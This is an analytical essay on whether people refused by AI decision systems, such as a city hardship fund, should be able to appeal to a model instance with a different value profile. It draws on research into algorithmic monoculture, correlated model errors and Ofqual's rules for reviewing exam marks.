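# Appealing an automated refusal to an AI with different values

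## The problem and the proposed remedy

An organisation that uses AI to decide applications for jobs, loans, refunds or welfare grants can run many copies of one model and give them different instructions about what matters. The same application may then succeed with one copy and fail with another. One proposed remedy is to let refused applicants appeal to another copy with different priorities.

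Suppose a city runs a hardship fund. Its rule allows a grant to any resident who faces serious hardship and cannot reasonably meet the cost alone. A care worker asks for £900 to clear her rent arrears after six weeks off sick. She has £700 in savings, which she is keeping to repair the car she drives to her clients. One copy of the model works from a strict description of the fund's priorities, under which applicants should use their own money before public money, and refuses. Another copy works from a lenient description that puts preventing a worse crisis ahead of conserving the fund. It grants the £900 because without a car she would soon lose her wages too. Both copies had the same file, got every fact in it right, and differed only in how they applied the word "reasonably".

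An *instance* is a running copy of the model set up to decide a case. Its *value profile* is the written description of values and priorities that the operator tells it to apply. *Decision-maker variance* means differences in outcome that come from who decides a case rather than from the case itself. The care worker's £900 is a clear example, because changing only the decision-maker reverses the answer on the same file.

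### Why a designer might want deciders that differ

The obvious remedy is to give every instance the same profile. Some designers resist this because they favour *distributional pluralism*, the aim that a model's answers to a question should occur in the same proportions as a human population's. If 60 in 100 residents would pay the care worker, then on this view about 60 in 100 instances should pay her too. A single strict profile would give the majority's judgement no weight on any file like hers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) argues more generally that where people hold diverse values, a large language model (the type of text-producing system behind chatbots) with uniform outputs inevitably favours one part of the population.

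Another argument is that if one model decides everywhere, the people it refuses have nowhere else to go. Researchers call this arrangement *algorithmic monoculture*, after the practice of planting a single crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) named the resulting harm *outcome homogenisation*, the extent to which particular people or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they meet. Its tests on fairness benchmarks showed that decision-makers that share training data reliably produce more of it. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes people refused everywhere as stuck behind a bottleneck that cuts them off from many opportunities at once.

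The largest measurement so far, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses the records of pymetrics, a vendor that has job applicants play online games measuring traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. The vendor trains a classifier for each client on the game results of the client's current employees. Employers rarely look further at applicants the classifier does not recommend. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

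On average the models turned down 41.8% of applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If refusals were independent and all positions refused at the average rate, that figure would be about 3% (0.418 to the fourth power), but this is a rough estimate because some positions are stricter than others. The paper's baseline uses each position's actual rate, and the share of people refused everywhere exceeded it at every number of applications examined. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed at all ten. The same test found no excess of people rejected everywhere in an earlier experiment, in which economists sent some 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms.

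Bommasani and colleagues also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, and when the simulation limited people to a plausible range of positions, they needed 25 applications each to bring the share refused everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

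The paper acknowledges that it had no outside measure of how good the applicants were, so some of the people refused everywhere may have suited none of the jobs. The models also worked from the same stored game results, which an applicant could not replace for 330 days. Similarly, a second instance reviewing an appeal would start from the file that the first decider saw.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that using different models helps less than one might hope. The paper describes a simulated market of up to 20 firms, in which each firm picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same pool of résumés for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings of 20 firms had been unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all of them (0.75 to the twentieth power). The actual share was around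 20%. The pool had only 60 résumés, and a résumé that fits the job badly should be rejected by most firms, but the gap is still large. The simulation varied the model and not the values, so it does not settle how much appealing to an AI with different values would help.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though varied algorithms change which ten. Varied algorithms do let more people through if every firm hires anyone above a fixed pass mark, because each candidate needs to pass only once, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that this implicitly assumes variety creates more jobs.

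Whether appeals to a hardship fund increase the number of grants depends on the budget. If the city pays everyone who qualifies, a second look by a different decider adds grants, and the city bears the cost. If it has £90,000 for the year, enough for 100 grants of £900, each grant won on appeal leaves less money for other applicants. Hardship funds also differ from hiring, where a job-seeker can apply to many employers and variety among them gives her several chances. The care worker has only one fund to apply to, so even if the AI instances deciding its cases vary, she gets one decision, which may happen to go her way, and needs an appeal to get a second.

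Even a single draw is arguably worth having, because it gives people near the line some chance, while a uniform strict profile gives them none. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have unequal claims to a good that cannot be divided, fairness requires giving them chances in proportion to their claims. Hedden and Raghavan find this far from obvious, because perhaps the good should simply go to those with the strongest claims. Their objection is weaker in the care worker's case, because the two profiles differ on how strong her claim is.

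Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the argument that varied decision-makers have more information between them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a group of decision-makers can choose worse overall when all of them adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each of them used before. In the simplest version, two firms hire one candidate each. Two independent judgements carry more information than one judgement used twice, so the pair of people hired can be better. Hedden and Raghavan accept this, but add that a designer could do at least as well by combining the varied algorithms into one, if that were practical.

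However, the argument does not apply well to value profiles, because it assumes that the candidates have a true ranking, which each algorithm estimates with its own errors. No such fact underlies the disagreement between the strict and the lenient instance. Pooling their answers would produce a compromise, with no reason to expect it to be more accurate. The case for varied profiles therefore has to rest mainly on representation, the idea that a divided public should not be given an AI with a single set of values.

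### The cost, and the appeal

The drawback is that similar cases can get different answers. Suppose a share *q* of the instances is lenient, and the fund assigns files at random. Two applicants with identical files on which the profiles disagree will get different answers with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 48% if 60% of the instances are lenient. The probability peaks at 50% when the profiles are evenly split, so distributional pluralism makes chance matter most on the questions that most divide the public. The effect is smaller over the whole caseload. If the profiles disagree on one file in five, about one identical pair in ten will get different answers.

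Some inconsistency would remain even under a single profile. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested automated decisions on consumer complaints by rewriting each complaint in different styles. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, and disagreement persisted among rewrites that had passed an independent check on the facts. Averaging over three styles reduced the disagreement by less than one percentage point. This variation comes from wording rather than values, so a fund with several profiles would have it in addition to the variation it had chosen.

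The proposed remedy keeps the varied profiles but lets refused applicants appeal, in case they were assigned an unfavourable one. The *first instance* makes the original decision, and a *reviewing instance* considers any appeal. In an *opposite-profile review*, a refusal under the strict profile goes to a lenient reviewer, and vice versa. The care worker's file would therefore go to a lenient instance, which would probably grant her the £900 if it were free to decide afresh. The remedy is usually a *one-sided appeal*, open only to refused applicants, because those who received a grant the first time have no reason to complain.

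### Contesting a decision and changing one's case

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish two responses to a refusal. In *recourse*, the applicant accepts the decision as valid and changes something to qualify. The care worker could put her £700 towards the rent and apply again for the remaining £200, but her account would then be empty and her car still broken. In *contestation*, she maintains that the decision was wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it.

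They use "wrong" to mean wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. A refusal is wrong in this sense if the data were false, for example because the care worker's file lists savings she has already spent, or if the system never considered relevant evidence, such as an eviction notice. Their remaining ground is *predictive multiplicity*, where models that the data support equally well give conflicting answers about the same person. At first sight, this looks like the care worker's situation.

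Suppose a lender could have trained ten equally good models, and seven would refuse a certain borrower while three would approve her. Three of the models are wrong about her if refusal is correct, and seven are wrong if approval is correct. A lender who picked one at random therefore ran at least a 30% risk of picking a model that gets her wrong, and Freiesleben and colleagues treat that risk as a meaningful basis for a challenge.

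The step works only if the models can be right or wrong about something, in this case whether the borrower's true chance of repaying meets the lender's own threshold. Two value profiles need not share any such target, and the strict and lenient instances may each have applied their own priorities perfectly. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside challenges to the decision-maker's ethical norms, and an appeal to an instance with the opposite profile can be such a challenge. The care worker is asking for her case to be judged by other values, without changing her circumstances or having to identify a mistake, so her appeal is neither recourse nor contestation in their sense.

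A looser definition would include her. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, define contestability as whatever enables affected people to challenge, scrutinise and influence a system's outcomes or its future decisions. They also use "recourse" for mechanisms that let people dispute a particular outcome, so the word's meaning varies between authors.

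### What earlier proposals had in mind

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws on Australian administrative law for guidance on how people could challenge automated decisions. In Australia, the usual first step in challenging an official decision is an internal merits review, in which the agency reconsiders the facts, the law and the policy, and can replace its old decision with a new one. A court conducting judicial review can only consider whether the process was lawful and, if it was not, order the original decision-maker to decide again. The paper turns each feature of this system into questions for designers of automated decisions. For internal review, the questions are whether a human or an algorithm would carry it out, and whether an algorithmic review would "simply result in the same decision".

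Many systems would make the same decision on appeal. The hiring simulation described above was possible because the vendor's models always return the same score for the same input, so appealing to such a model with the same application would not change the result. A language model's output may vary slightly between runs, but the applicant would then be relying on chance. One remedy is to use a reviewer with a different value profile, because its values could lead to a different decision.

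*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), by the same three authors, analysed 65 published submissions to the Australian government's 2019 consultation on ethical principles for AI, all of which touched on contesting decisions. Only a couple of respondents considered contesting a decision inside the AI system or through another one. Most wanted the routes that already exist for human decisions, such as internal review, an ombudsman, a regulator or the courts. A number insisted on a human reviewer, and one claimed that everyone has a right to a final determination by a person. National Australia Bank warned that a person who remakes the decision may introduce bias and produce a result that nobody can reproduce. The respondents were mainly academics and companies, so the count is a poor guide to what applicants would accept.

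Nobody seems to have tested an appeal from one value profile to another, either in a live service or in a trial. The closest evidence comes from courts and medicine, where a second person often reviews the first person's decision, and from experiments on how much a language model's answers change when its instructions change.

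## How different the second AI's opinion is

In an opposite-profile review, the reviewing instance may run on the same model as the first and differ only in a page of instructions. Whether it offers a real second opinion depends on how much that page changes its decisions and how often the two instances would make the same mistakes.

### Making and applying a value profile

An operator could write a strict profile and a lenient one, or derive profiles from judgements that people have already made, as *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) does. The researchers started with one person's ratings, for example of which chatbot replies she found toxic. They prompted an ordinary language model, the *encoder*, to read some of the ratings and write a short description of the values that might explain them. Another model, the *decoder*, used the description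 to predict how she would rate a new item. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

To measure how much of the information in a rater's earlier ratings her profile retains, the study compared decoders given no information about her, decoders given those ratings, and decoders given only the profile. Information about the rater lowers a decoder's log loss, a measure of prediction error that penalizes confident mistakes most. If the earlier ratings lower the loss by 0.10 and the profile by 0.07, the profile has kept 70% of the usable information. The best profiles kept more than 70% on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic replies and moral judgements.

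The 70% is a share of the information the decoder could get from the earlier ratings, and that information may itself be modest. It is not the share of ratings the decoder got right, or the share of someone's values that a profile captures. In the moral-judgement data, the researchers treated each written value, right or duty as a separate rater, so those "raters" were not people. Still, profiles did better than demographic details in every dataset that included such details except the political survey, where party affiliation is a strong clue.

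Sorensen and colleagues also searched 100 candidate profiles for the small set that best predicted ratings when each rater was matched to the closest profile. Two profiles kept 60% of the usable information about toxicity ratings and 51% about political opinions, and eight did about as well as giving each rater their own profile. One of the two toxicity profiles includes "High tolerance for offensive language" and the other "Sensitivity to potential harm", so they look much like a lenient and a strict decider. Grouping raters this way worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements, but still kept at least 20% of the usable information.

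An "opposite" profile makes sense only if people disagree mainly along one line. If residents disagree about hardship payments as the raters disagreed about toxicity, a strict and a lenient profile cover most of the range. But the hate-speech raters differed in many ways at once, with some tolerating profanity and others objecting to stereotypes. If views on hardship payments vary in the same way, a refused applicant may have no obvious opposite to appeal to.

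The profiles did at least shift the decoder's answers in sensible directions. On whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, the decoder gave "moral" a 92% probability under a profile that stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" 94% under one that put the collective good first. Another model, given two profiles and two sets of predictions, matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. This matching test used the profiles that disagreed most on each item, so its results are a best case, but an opposite-profile review would also choose profiles because they disagree.

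The main reason for caution is that the decoder had learned from thousands of ratings how a description translates into answers. A fund that pastes a profile into an ordinary model's instructions skips that training, so the 70% figure does not apply to its setup. Even the trained decoder was poor at predicting which items people would disagree about. A simulated panel of 100 profiles explained less than a fifth of the variation in how often real raters agreed, although the real agreement rates were also noisy because each item had only about five raters.

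### The priorities models have by default

A model has priorities even if nobody gives it a profile. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) measured these priorities with 50 clinical dilemmas, each offering two medically reasonable options. In one, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient go. Holding the patient promotes their interests and avoids harm, but violates autonomy and justice. The researchers gave all 50 cases once to 25 American physicians and ten times to each of 12 language models.

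In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The typical model, however, when asked repeatedly, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the cases. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians. An operator therefore cannot get distributional pluralism by running one model many times.

Different models had different priorities. Chandak and colleagues scored each option on four values, +1 for each value it promoted and −1 for each it violated, then estimated the weights that best explained each model's or physician's choices. Eight of the 12 models were as close to the physicians' pooled weights as 95% of individual physicians were. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the pooled physicians. The test found no significant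 difference between how much the models varied among themselves and how much the physicians did.

These weights are fairly rough. When other physicians relabelled which values each option served, the top priority changed for half of the models, although the models' ranking by distance from the physicians changed less. The physicians were also a convenience sample, mainly from academic medical centres.

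The same researchers edited the cases to see what would change a model's decisions. Rewording the value-laden sentences flipped fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when they reran the original text. Reversing the ethical content of those sentences flipped 23%. The models therefore responded more to values than to wording, but most decisions stayed the same even after a reversal. The models' instructions were unchanged throughout this experiment. Chandak and colleagues consider it an open question whether a single model can adopt different priorities on demand, and they cite evidence that this ability is limited.

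### What happens when the instructions change

The nearest legal evidence comes from simulated juries. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) used a language model to write 12 juror profiles, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and 500 criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models then played the jurors, and Wu scored the severity of each verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the gravest charge). Across the models, conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts than neutral ones, who were harsher than liberal ones. The strongly conservative jurors were always the harshest. So a profile can move a model's legal decisions in the direction the profile's author expects.

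Wu deliberately made the cases controversial, however, so profiles should matter less on an ordinary caseload. The profiles also contained life stories, such as that of a 28-year-old law firm assistant who rented in Chicago and had attended Black Lives Matter protests. The simulated jurors tended to be kinder to defendants whose backgrounds fitted their own politics, and some said they trusted a defendant because they too were parents or business owners. If a hardship fund gave its lenient instance a biography as well as a list of priorities, the instance might be lenient mainly towards people like its character, which the fund would not want.

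Experiments on dividing goods produced weaker results. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) told models to care about a particular idea of fairness and checked whether their allocations followed it.

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, about 17% of GPT-4o's answers complied with an instruction to minimise inequality, and every other model did worse. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions better. But *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found no dependable effect from adding one sentence to the prompt, such as "You are a generous person who cares about the well-being of others", when asking models how fair various divisions were. Some models changed their ratings, but the generous persona raised perceived fairness by some standards and lowered it by others.

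The contrast may arise because models' training data includes a great deal about how conservatives and liberals view crime, while "minimise inequality" requires them to work out an allocation. A profile labelled lenient may not produce lenient decisions, so an operator would have to run both profiles over a batch of old files and count how many refusals become grants and how many grants become refusals.

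### Ploug and Holm on AI second opinions

The fullest argument for letting one AI check another comes from medicine. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, start from the premise that people have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm. AI diagnosis will harm some patients, because no system is perfectly accurate or free of bias. A patient could refuse AI, but she would then lose its benefits and still have no way to correct a wrong diagnosis. A second opinion lets her challenge the diagnosis and keep the benefits, so Ploug and Holm conclude that she should have a right to one.

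They argue that a doctor can sometimes give her own second opinion, since she may reconsider the same symptoms and notice what she missed. A "locked" AI model, meaning one that no longer changes, cannot do this because it repeats its answer, including any mistakes, as the hiring vendor's models did. A model that keeps learning is little better, because it will rarely change much between a diagnosis and a second opinion.

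Ploug and Holm think the second opinion could come from another AI system instead of a human, if its model is substantially independent of the first. They expect competition between vendors to make such systems affordable, and they worry that doctors who work alongside AI will come to rely on it and lose some of their own skill. But they leave open what would make one AI's diagnosis substantially independent of another's.

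A language model is not strictly locked, since its answers can vary from run to run, but the repeated answers in Chandak and colleagues' study suggest that it often behaves as if it were. Even so, the argument does not apply when the value profile changes, because the profile is part of the input. The same model with a different profile is answering a different question and may well give a different answer. Ploug and Holm would find that worrying in a diagnosis, where the patient either has the disease or does not, but it is the purpose of an opposite-profile review. Their demand for independence still applies to everything in the file that an instance can get right or wrong, such as the applicant's income.

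### How often two deciders make the same mistake

*Error correlation* measures this kind of independence. It is 0 if two deciders are wrong on the same cases only as often as they would be by chance, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. Suppose each decider gets a share *p* of cases wrong, and the error correlation is *r*. When the first decider is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

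If the first and second deciders each get 20% of cases wrong, the first gets 200 out of 1,000 files wrong and 800 right. If the second then looks at all 1,000, the results are as follows.

| Error correlation | Chance of repeating an error | Errors repeated, out of 200 | New errors, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 72 | 128 |
| 0.77 | about 82% | 163 | 37 |

At a correlation of 0.77, the reviewer has less than a one in five chance of deciding a wrongful refusal correctly. With no correlation, shown in the last column, the reviewer fixes 160 errors but makes 160 new ones, so the fund still gets 200 files wrong if the second answer simply replaces the first. Independence reduces errors only if something else directs the reviewer to cases the first decider got wrong, for instance if people with wrongful refusals are more likely to appeal than people with correct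 ones.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. He calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the stated probability. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, which hardly changed when he left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

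The 0.77 correlation should not be applied directly to the fund, because it measures more than shared mistakes. If two forecasters answered "50%" to every question, their errors would be identical and the correlation would be 1, although neither had misread anything. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects how surprising the outcomes were. The models are also old, so the bottom row of the table is an illustration, not an estimate.

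Kim and colleagues, who ran the hiring market simulation described earlier, also measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Getting the reviewing AI from another vendor therefore helps less if both vendors' models are accurate.

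These percentages cannot go into the formula above because a hardship fund makes a yes-or-no decision, and two deciders who both get it wrong always give the same answer. For the fund, the relevant figure is how often both are wrong. The résumé ratings in the same study are closer to this situation. The researchers compared each model's score with a human rating, and the differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. However, the human ratings were subjective. If a rater was unusually harsh on a résumé, every model would seem too generous, so some of the 0.65 may reflect one person's taste rather than errors the models share.

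Kim and colleagues also found that a model marking other models' answers overrates models less accurate than itself, because it counts a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A reviewing instance could likewise confirm a refusal because it misreads the file in the same way the first AI did.

A more recent benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the answers, but that no vote can extract them.

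The 98.4% is about what random guessing would produce. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right about 98.7% of the time (1 minus 0.75 to the fifteenth power). The vote's loss to the best model is also unsurprising, because the panel included models that scored below 60%. The average model scored about 75%, so the vote did better than a model picked at random. But if 15 models of that accuracy had made independent errors, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The vote scored only 84%, which is better evidence that the models' errors overlap, though a few questions were unanswerable because they relied on a document the models did not have.

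All of these studies compare different models. Two instances of the same model that differ only in their profiles should, if anything, share more mistakes than different models do.

### Disagreements about values and mistakes about facts

In the care worker's original case, both instances read the file correctly but disagreed about whether she could reasonably use her £700. A different profile can change that decision. Suppose her bank statement also shows £2,400 arriving from another account of her own, and the model mistakes this transfer for earnings. The strict instance refuses because she does not appear to be in hardship. The lenient instance has the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model reads a text, so it may well make the same mistake. If it does, it will also refuse, even though it puts a higher priority on preventing a crisis, because she will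 not appear to be facing one.

*SLMJury* (2026) comes close to testing this. It had small language models judge whether answers were correct, and told some to be strict and others to be lenient. The stronger judges' accuracy hardly changed. This is encouraging for an operator who wants a profile to change priorities without distorting the facts, but it also suggests that a new profile will not fix a factual error. The result is not proof, because a judge's accuracy can stay the same while its mistakes move to different cases.

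Weaker judges were less stable. They tended to accept wrong answers under the lenient instructions, apparently because they were now judging whether the attempt was reasonable. Phi-4-mini, a small model, fell from 87.6% accuracy to 75.7% under the strict instructions when it had room to reason at length, because it began to treat correct answers as doubtful. A fund that ran a cheap model with a strict profile might likewise refuse people because the profile led the model to discount good evidence. A lenient reviewer could undo some of those refusals, but it might also accept claims that the file does not support.

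Facts and values are not always easy to separate, either. A profile that stresses preventing crises may lead an instance to search the file for an eviction notice that the strict instance missed. Changing the values would then also correct a factual mistake. How often this happens would have to be measured, and it probably depends on the model and the length of the files.

A different model is more likely to catch the £2,400 error on review, but it also has its own default priorities. If it grants what the first model refused, the operator cannot tell from the decision alone whether it detected the transfer or simply gives hardship a different weight. The operator could distinguish these explanations by changing the model and the profile one at a time. Files with a planted trap, such as the transfer, would show how often a misreading persists after each change. Files with undisputed facts,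 like the care worker's original application, would show how often a change of values alone reverses the decision.

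## How the review is run and when it may change the decision

Before anyone looks at the care worker's appeal, the fund must decide who chooses the reviewing profile, what the reviewer reads, what would justify changing the refusal, and whose answer stands if the two instances disagree. These choices constrain each other. For example, a reviewer that may only correct mistakes usually has to see how the first instance reached its decision.

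### Choosing the reviewer's profile

The fund could draw the reviewer at random from the same pool as the first instance. If 40% of its instances are strict, the care worker has a 40% chance of meeting another strict one. Since models mostly repeat their answers, that appeal would usually end in another refusal. But nobody can steer a random draw, and it keeps the population's mix of values at the appeal stage.

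An opposite-profile rule guarantees her a lenient reviewer because a strict instance refused her first. If a lenient instance had refused her because it mistook the £2,400 transfer for earnings, the rule would have sent her to a strict reviewer. That reviewer would have refused her because of her £700 in savings, even if it had caught the mistake. She would have needed a different model with the same lenient profile. The rule also requires an opposite profile, which does not always exist.

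The applicant could choose whether the review uses another profile or another model, since she often knows what she is complaining about. She would ask for another profile if she objects to the fund's priorities, or another model if she thinks the AI misread her bank statement. But she has a strong incentive to pick the most generous profile if she understands the profiles, and can only guess which to choose if she doesn't.

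A single fixed appeal profile applies the same values to every appeal, so two people who appeal on identical files should get the same answer. But that profile then becomes the fund's real policy for everyone who appeals. If the city can agree on one profile with enough authority to overrule the others, it has to explain why it doesn't use that profile from the start.

England's exam boards use something like a fixed profile, because examiners and reviewers of a paper all apply the same mark scheme. Ofqual, the exams regulator, requires the boards to train their reviewers and monitor them for consistency. Its *GCE Qualification Level Guidance*, which covers A levels, also bars anyone with a personal interest in the outcome from conducting a review. One example it gives is a person whose salary depends on how many errors they find. An AI reviewer whose profile included an instruction to keep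 reversals below 10% would create much the same problem.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewing instance could get the care worker's file alone, or the file together with the refusal and the reasons for it. Exam researchers have studied this choice for decades. In a 1979 experiment described in Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), senior examiners re-marked 100 exam scripts that still carried the first examiner's marks and comments, and 100 clean ones. Their marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.74 on the annotated scripts and 5.51 on the clean ones. Seeing the original marks evidently led the senior examiners to give marks closer to them.

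Hiding the first decision may make a review more independent without making it more accurate. Ofqual tested accuracy by having 32 senior examiners re-examine 280 scripts from three exams, sometimes with the original marks visible and sometimes without. Its benchmark for each script was the average of all the blind re-marks, on the theory that individual examiners' errors would cancel out. Blind re-marking by one examiner changed marks more often than a review with the original marks visible, but the results were slightly further from the benchmark overall, even though a benchmark made from blind re-marks would have been expected to favour them.

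Ofqual explains that a blind re-marker can misread or miss part of an answer just as the first examiner could, and doesn't have the first examiner's notes to help. The same would apply to the fund. If the strict instance gives as a reason that the care worker earned £2,400 in March, a reviewer can check that figure against her bank statement. A reviewer with only the file has to avoid the same mistake without that help.

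It is harder to say how much an earlier refusal would influence a language model. A fund could measure this by giving the reviewing instance the same batch of old files three times, with no earlier decision attached, with a refusal and with a grant, and comparing the answers to see how much the attached decision changes them.

Reviewers can also lean towards the applicant. The scripts in Ofqual's study had already been through real reviews in 2014, so Ofqual could compare those reviews with the ones done for research. In one exam, the real reviewers had lowered 23% of the marks, while the research examiners lowered 38%. The other two exams showed the same pattern. Ofqual suggests that reviewers may hesitate to take marks from a real candidate, though it also considers whether examiners had become more severe in the months between. An AI reviewer might also favour the applicant if it knows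 it is reading an appeal, or if a moving letter comes with it.

As a compromise, the reviewer could decide from the file alone and record its answer, then see the first decision and explain every difference. This keeps its initial judgment independent and still lets it check the first decision's reasons. Under Ofqual's guidance, a decision-maker who consults a senior examiner must similarly treat the examiner's report as one piece of evidence and not as the decision. Reviewing a case twice takes people a lot of time. One examiner in the study reported that two colleagues needed an hour on the phone to settle their differences over ten scripts. Instances of a model should need far less time.

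### Fresh decision or error-only review

In a *fresh decision*, the reviewer decides the case anew and its answer replaces the first. In an *error-only review*, it may change the decision only if the first decider made a mistake. In the care worker's case, a lenient reviewer deciding afresh would pay the £900. A reviewer looking for errors would let the refusal stand, because the strict instance had every fact right and had read "reasonably" in a way the word allows.

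Ofqual faced this choice over GCSEs and A levels, which pupils in England usually take at 16 and 18. A school could pay for a review of a pupil's marks, and reviewers were already supposed to change a mark only if the original could not be justified. However, they appear to have often changed marks that could be justified. In 2014 over 80% of mark changes were within the *tolerance*, the range by which two equally skilled examiners may legitimately differ. Some teachers called it a "one way bet" to request a review for a candidate just below a grade boundary, where one or two marks could raise the grade, and most of the scripts sent for review came from such candidates.

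Ofqual's researchers tested a rule that ignored any change within a tolerance of two or three marks. It stopped most changes but left the marks further from the benchmark than an ordinary review did, and the wider tolerance was worse. Some small changes corrected real errors, and a numerical rule could not separate these from differences of opinion. The researchers concluded that the distinction requires expert judgement.

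Ofqual's *Decisions on marking reviews and appeals, grade boundaries and the Code* (May 2016) adopted an error-only rule. Exam boards must correct any marking error, however small, and otherwise leave the mark alone. The rule was meant to protect candidates who had not asked for a review, because they would lose out if those who asked could swap one legitimate mark for a better one. Most respondents to the consultation agreed. Those who disagreed argued that a student should have the highest mark possible, that "reasonable" is hard to define, or that only a blind re-mark would be fair.

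The rule took effect that August and still applies. Under Ofqual's guidance, a *marking error* is a mark that could not reasonably have been awarded, given the student's answer, the mark scheme and the board's procedures. For each question, the reviewer takes these steps:

1. Check for administrative errors, such as an answer nobody marked, and correct them.
2. If the question has only right and wrong marks, check that the mark was right.
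3. If it calls for academic judgement, first correct any mistake that has nothing to do with judgement. Then ask whether the examiner's judgement was unreasonable, and if so re-mark only as far as needed to remove the effect.
4. If there is no error, change nothing.

The reviewer must start from the mark under challenge and may not ask whether another mark would be better. Two trained examiners will often give the same answer different marks without either making a mistake, and Ofqual holds that a review should not give the student "a second go". An examiner's judgement is unreasonable if, for instance, it is stricter or more lenient than one could expect from a trained person applying the mark scheme properly. One school's *Post Results Services and Appeals Policy* (2026) describes the test to its pupils as whether the mark is one that "no reasonable examiner could properly have awarded".

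Getting reviewers to follow the rule proved difficult. Howard and Black (2017), in *Evaluation of Reviews of Marking and Moderation 2016*, had senior examiners and subject experts work out what mark the rule required for scripts that had already been reviewed. The original review had produced that mark on only 28% of the scripts. On 60% it had produced a different one, and in a third of those cases, or about one script in five overall, the reviewer seemed to have changed a mark that contained no error. On the remaining 12%, mostly in English literature, the experts could not agree on the right outcome. In a survey of some 1,250 reviewers, most understood the principle, but about half would give a candidate the benefit of the doubt where the first examiner had not.

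The rule seems to have had a limited effect. Small mark changes in English became less common in 2016, but the share of challenged grades that changed fell only from 19% the year before to 18%. A language model instructed to correct only errors could likewise make other changes, particularly if the reviewing profile also includes an instruction to give hardship the benefit of the doubt.

The fund could copy the rule almost word for word. A reviewer would correct the £2,400 misreading, because doing so involves no judgement. The reviewer would also overturn a refusal made on the grounds that the care worker should sell the car she needs for work, if no sensible reading of "reasonably" would require that. It would leave her original refusal in place.

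### The like-cases objection

Suppose a neighbour has the same job, arrears and £700 as the care worker, and a strict instance refuses him too. The care worker appeals and gets £900 from a lenient reviewer, while the neighbour accepts his refusal and gets nothing. The fund now treats them differently, though nothing in either file justifies it. This is Ofqual's argument applied to grants. If both answers were defensible, a reversal rewards the person who appealed. If the fund avoids this by correcting only errors, the reviewer's different values serve no purpose, and the fund might as well choose its reviewer for accuracy.

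The objection is serious, but it overlooks residents who were approved the first time. Another resident with the same file may have drawn a lenient instance and received her £900 without appealing. The care worker's appeal puts her level with that resident and ahead of the neighbour. Treatment was already unequal because it depended on which instance each resident drew, and now it also depends on who complains. That may be an improvement if the neighbour stayed quiet because he didn't need the money badly, but it is worse than the draw alone if he couldn't face another form.

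Grants also differ from grades. Universities and employers compare candidates by their grades, so when a review raises one student's mark, another student may lose a place. If the fund pays everyone who qualifies, the care worker's £900 doesn't make her neighbour any poorer, and refusing her the money to keep them equally badly off wouldn't help him. This argument fails when the budget is fixed, because he may then lose out.

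The fund could help the neighbour more directly by reviewing every refusal automatically, so that nobody has to ask. That would remove the advantage of appealing, but also most of the reason for having two profiles. If a lenient instance reviews every strict refusal and its answer stands, everyone gets what the lenient profile would have given them, so the fund could drop the strict instances and save the cost of running them.

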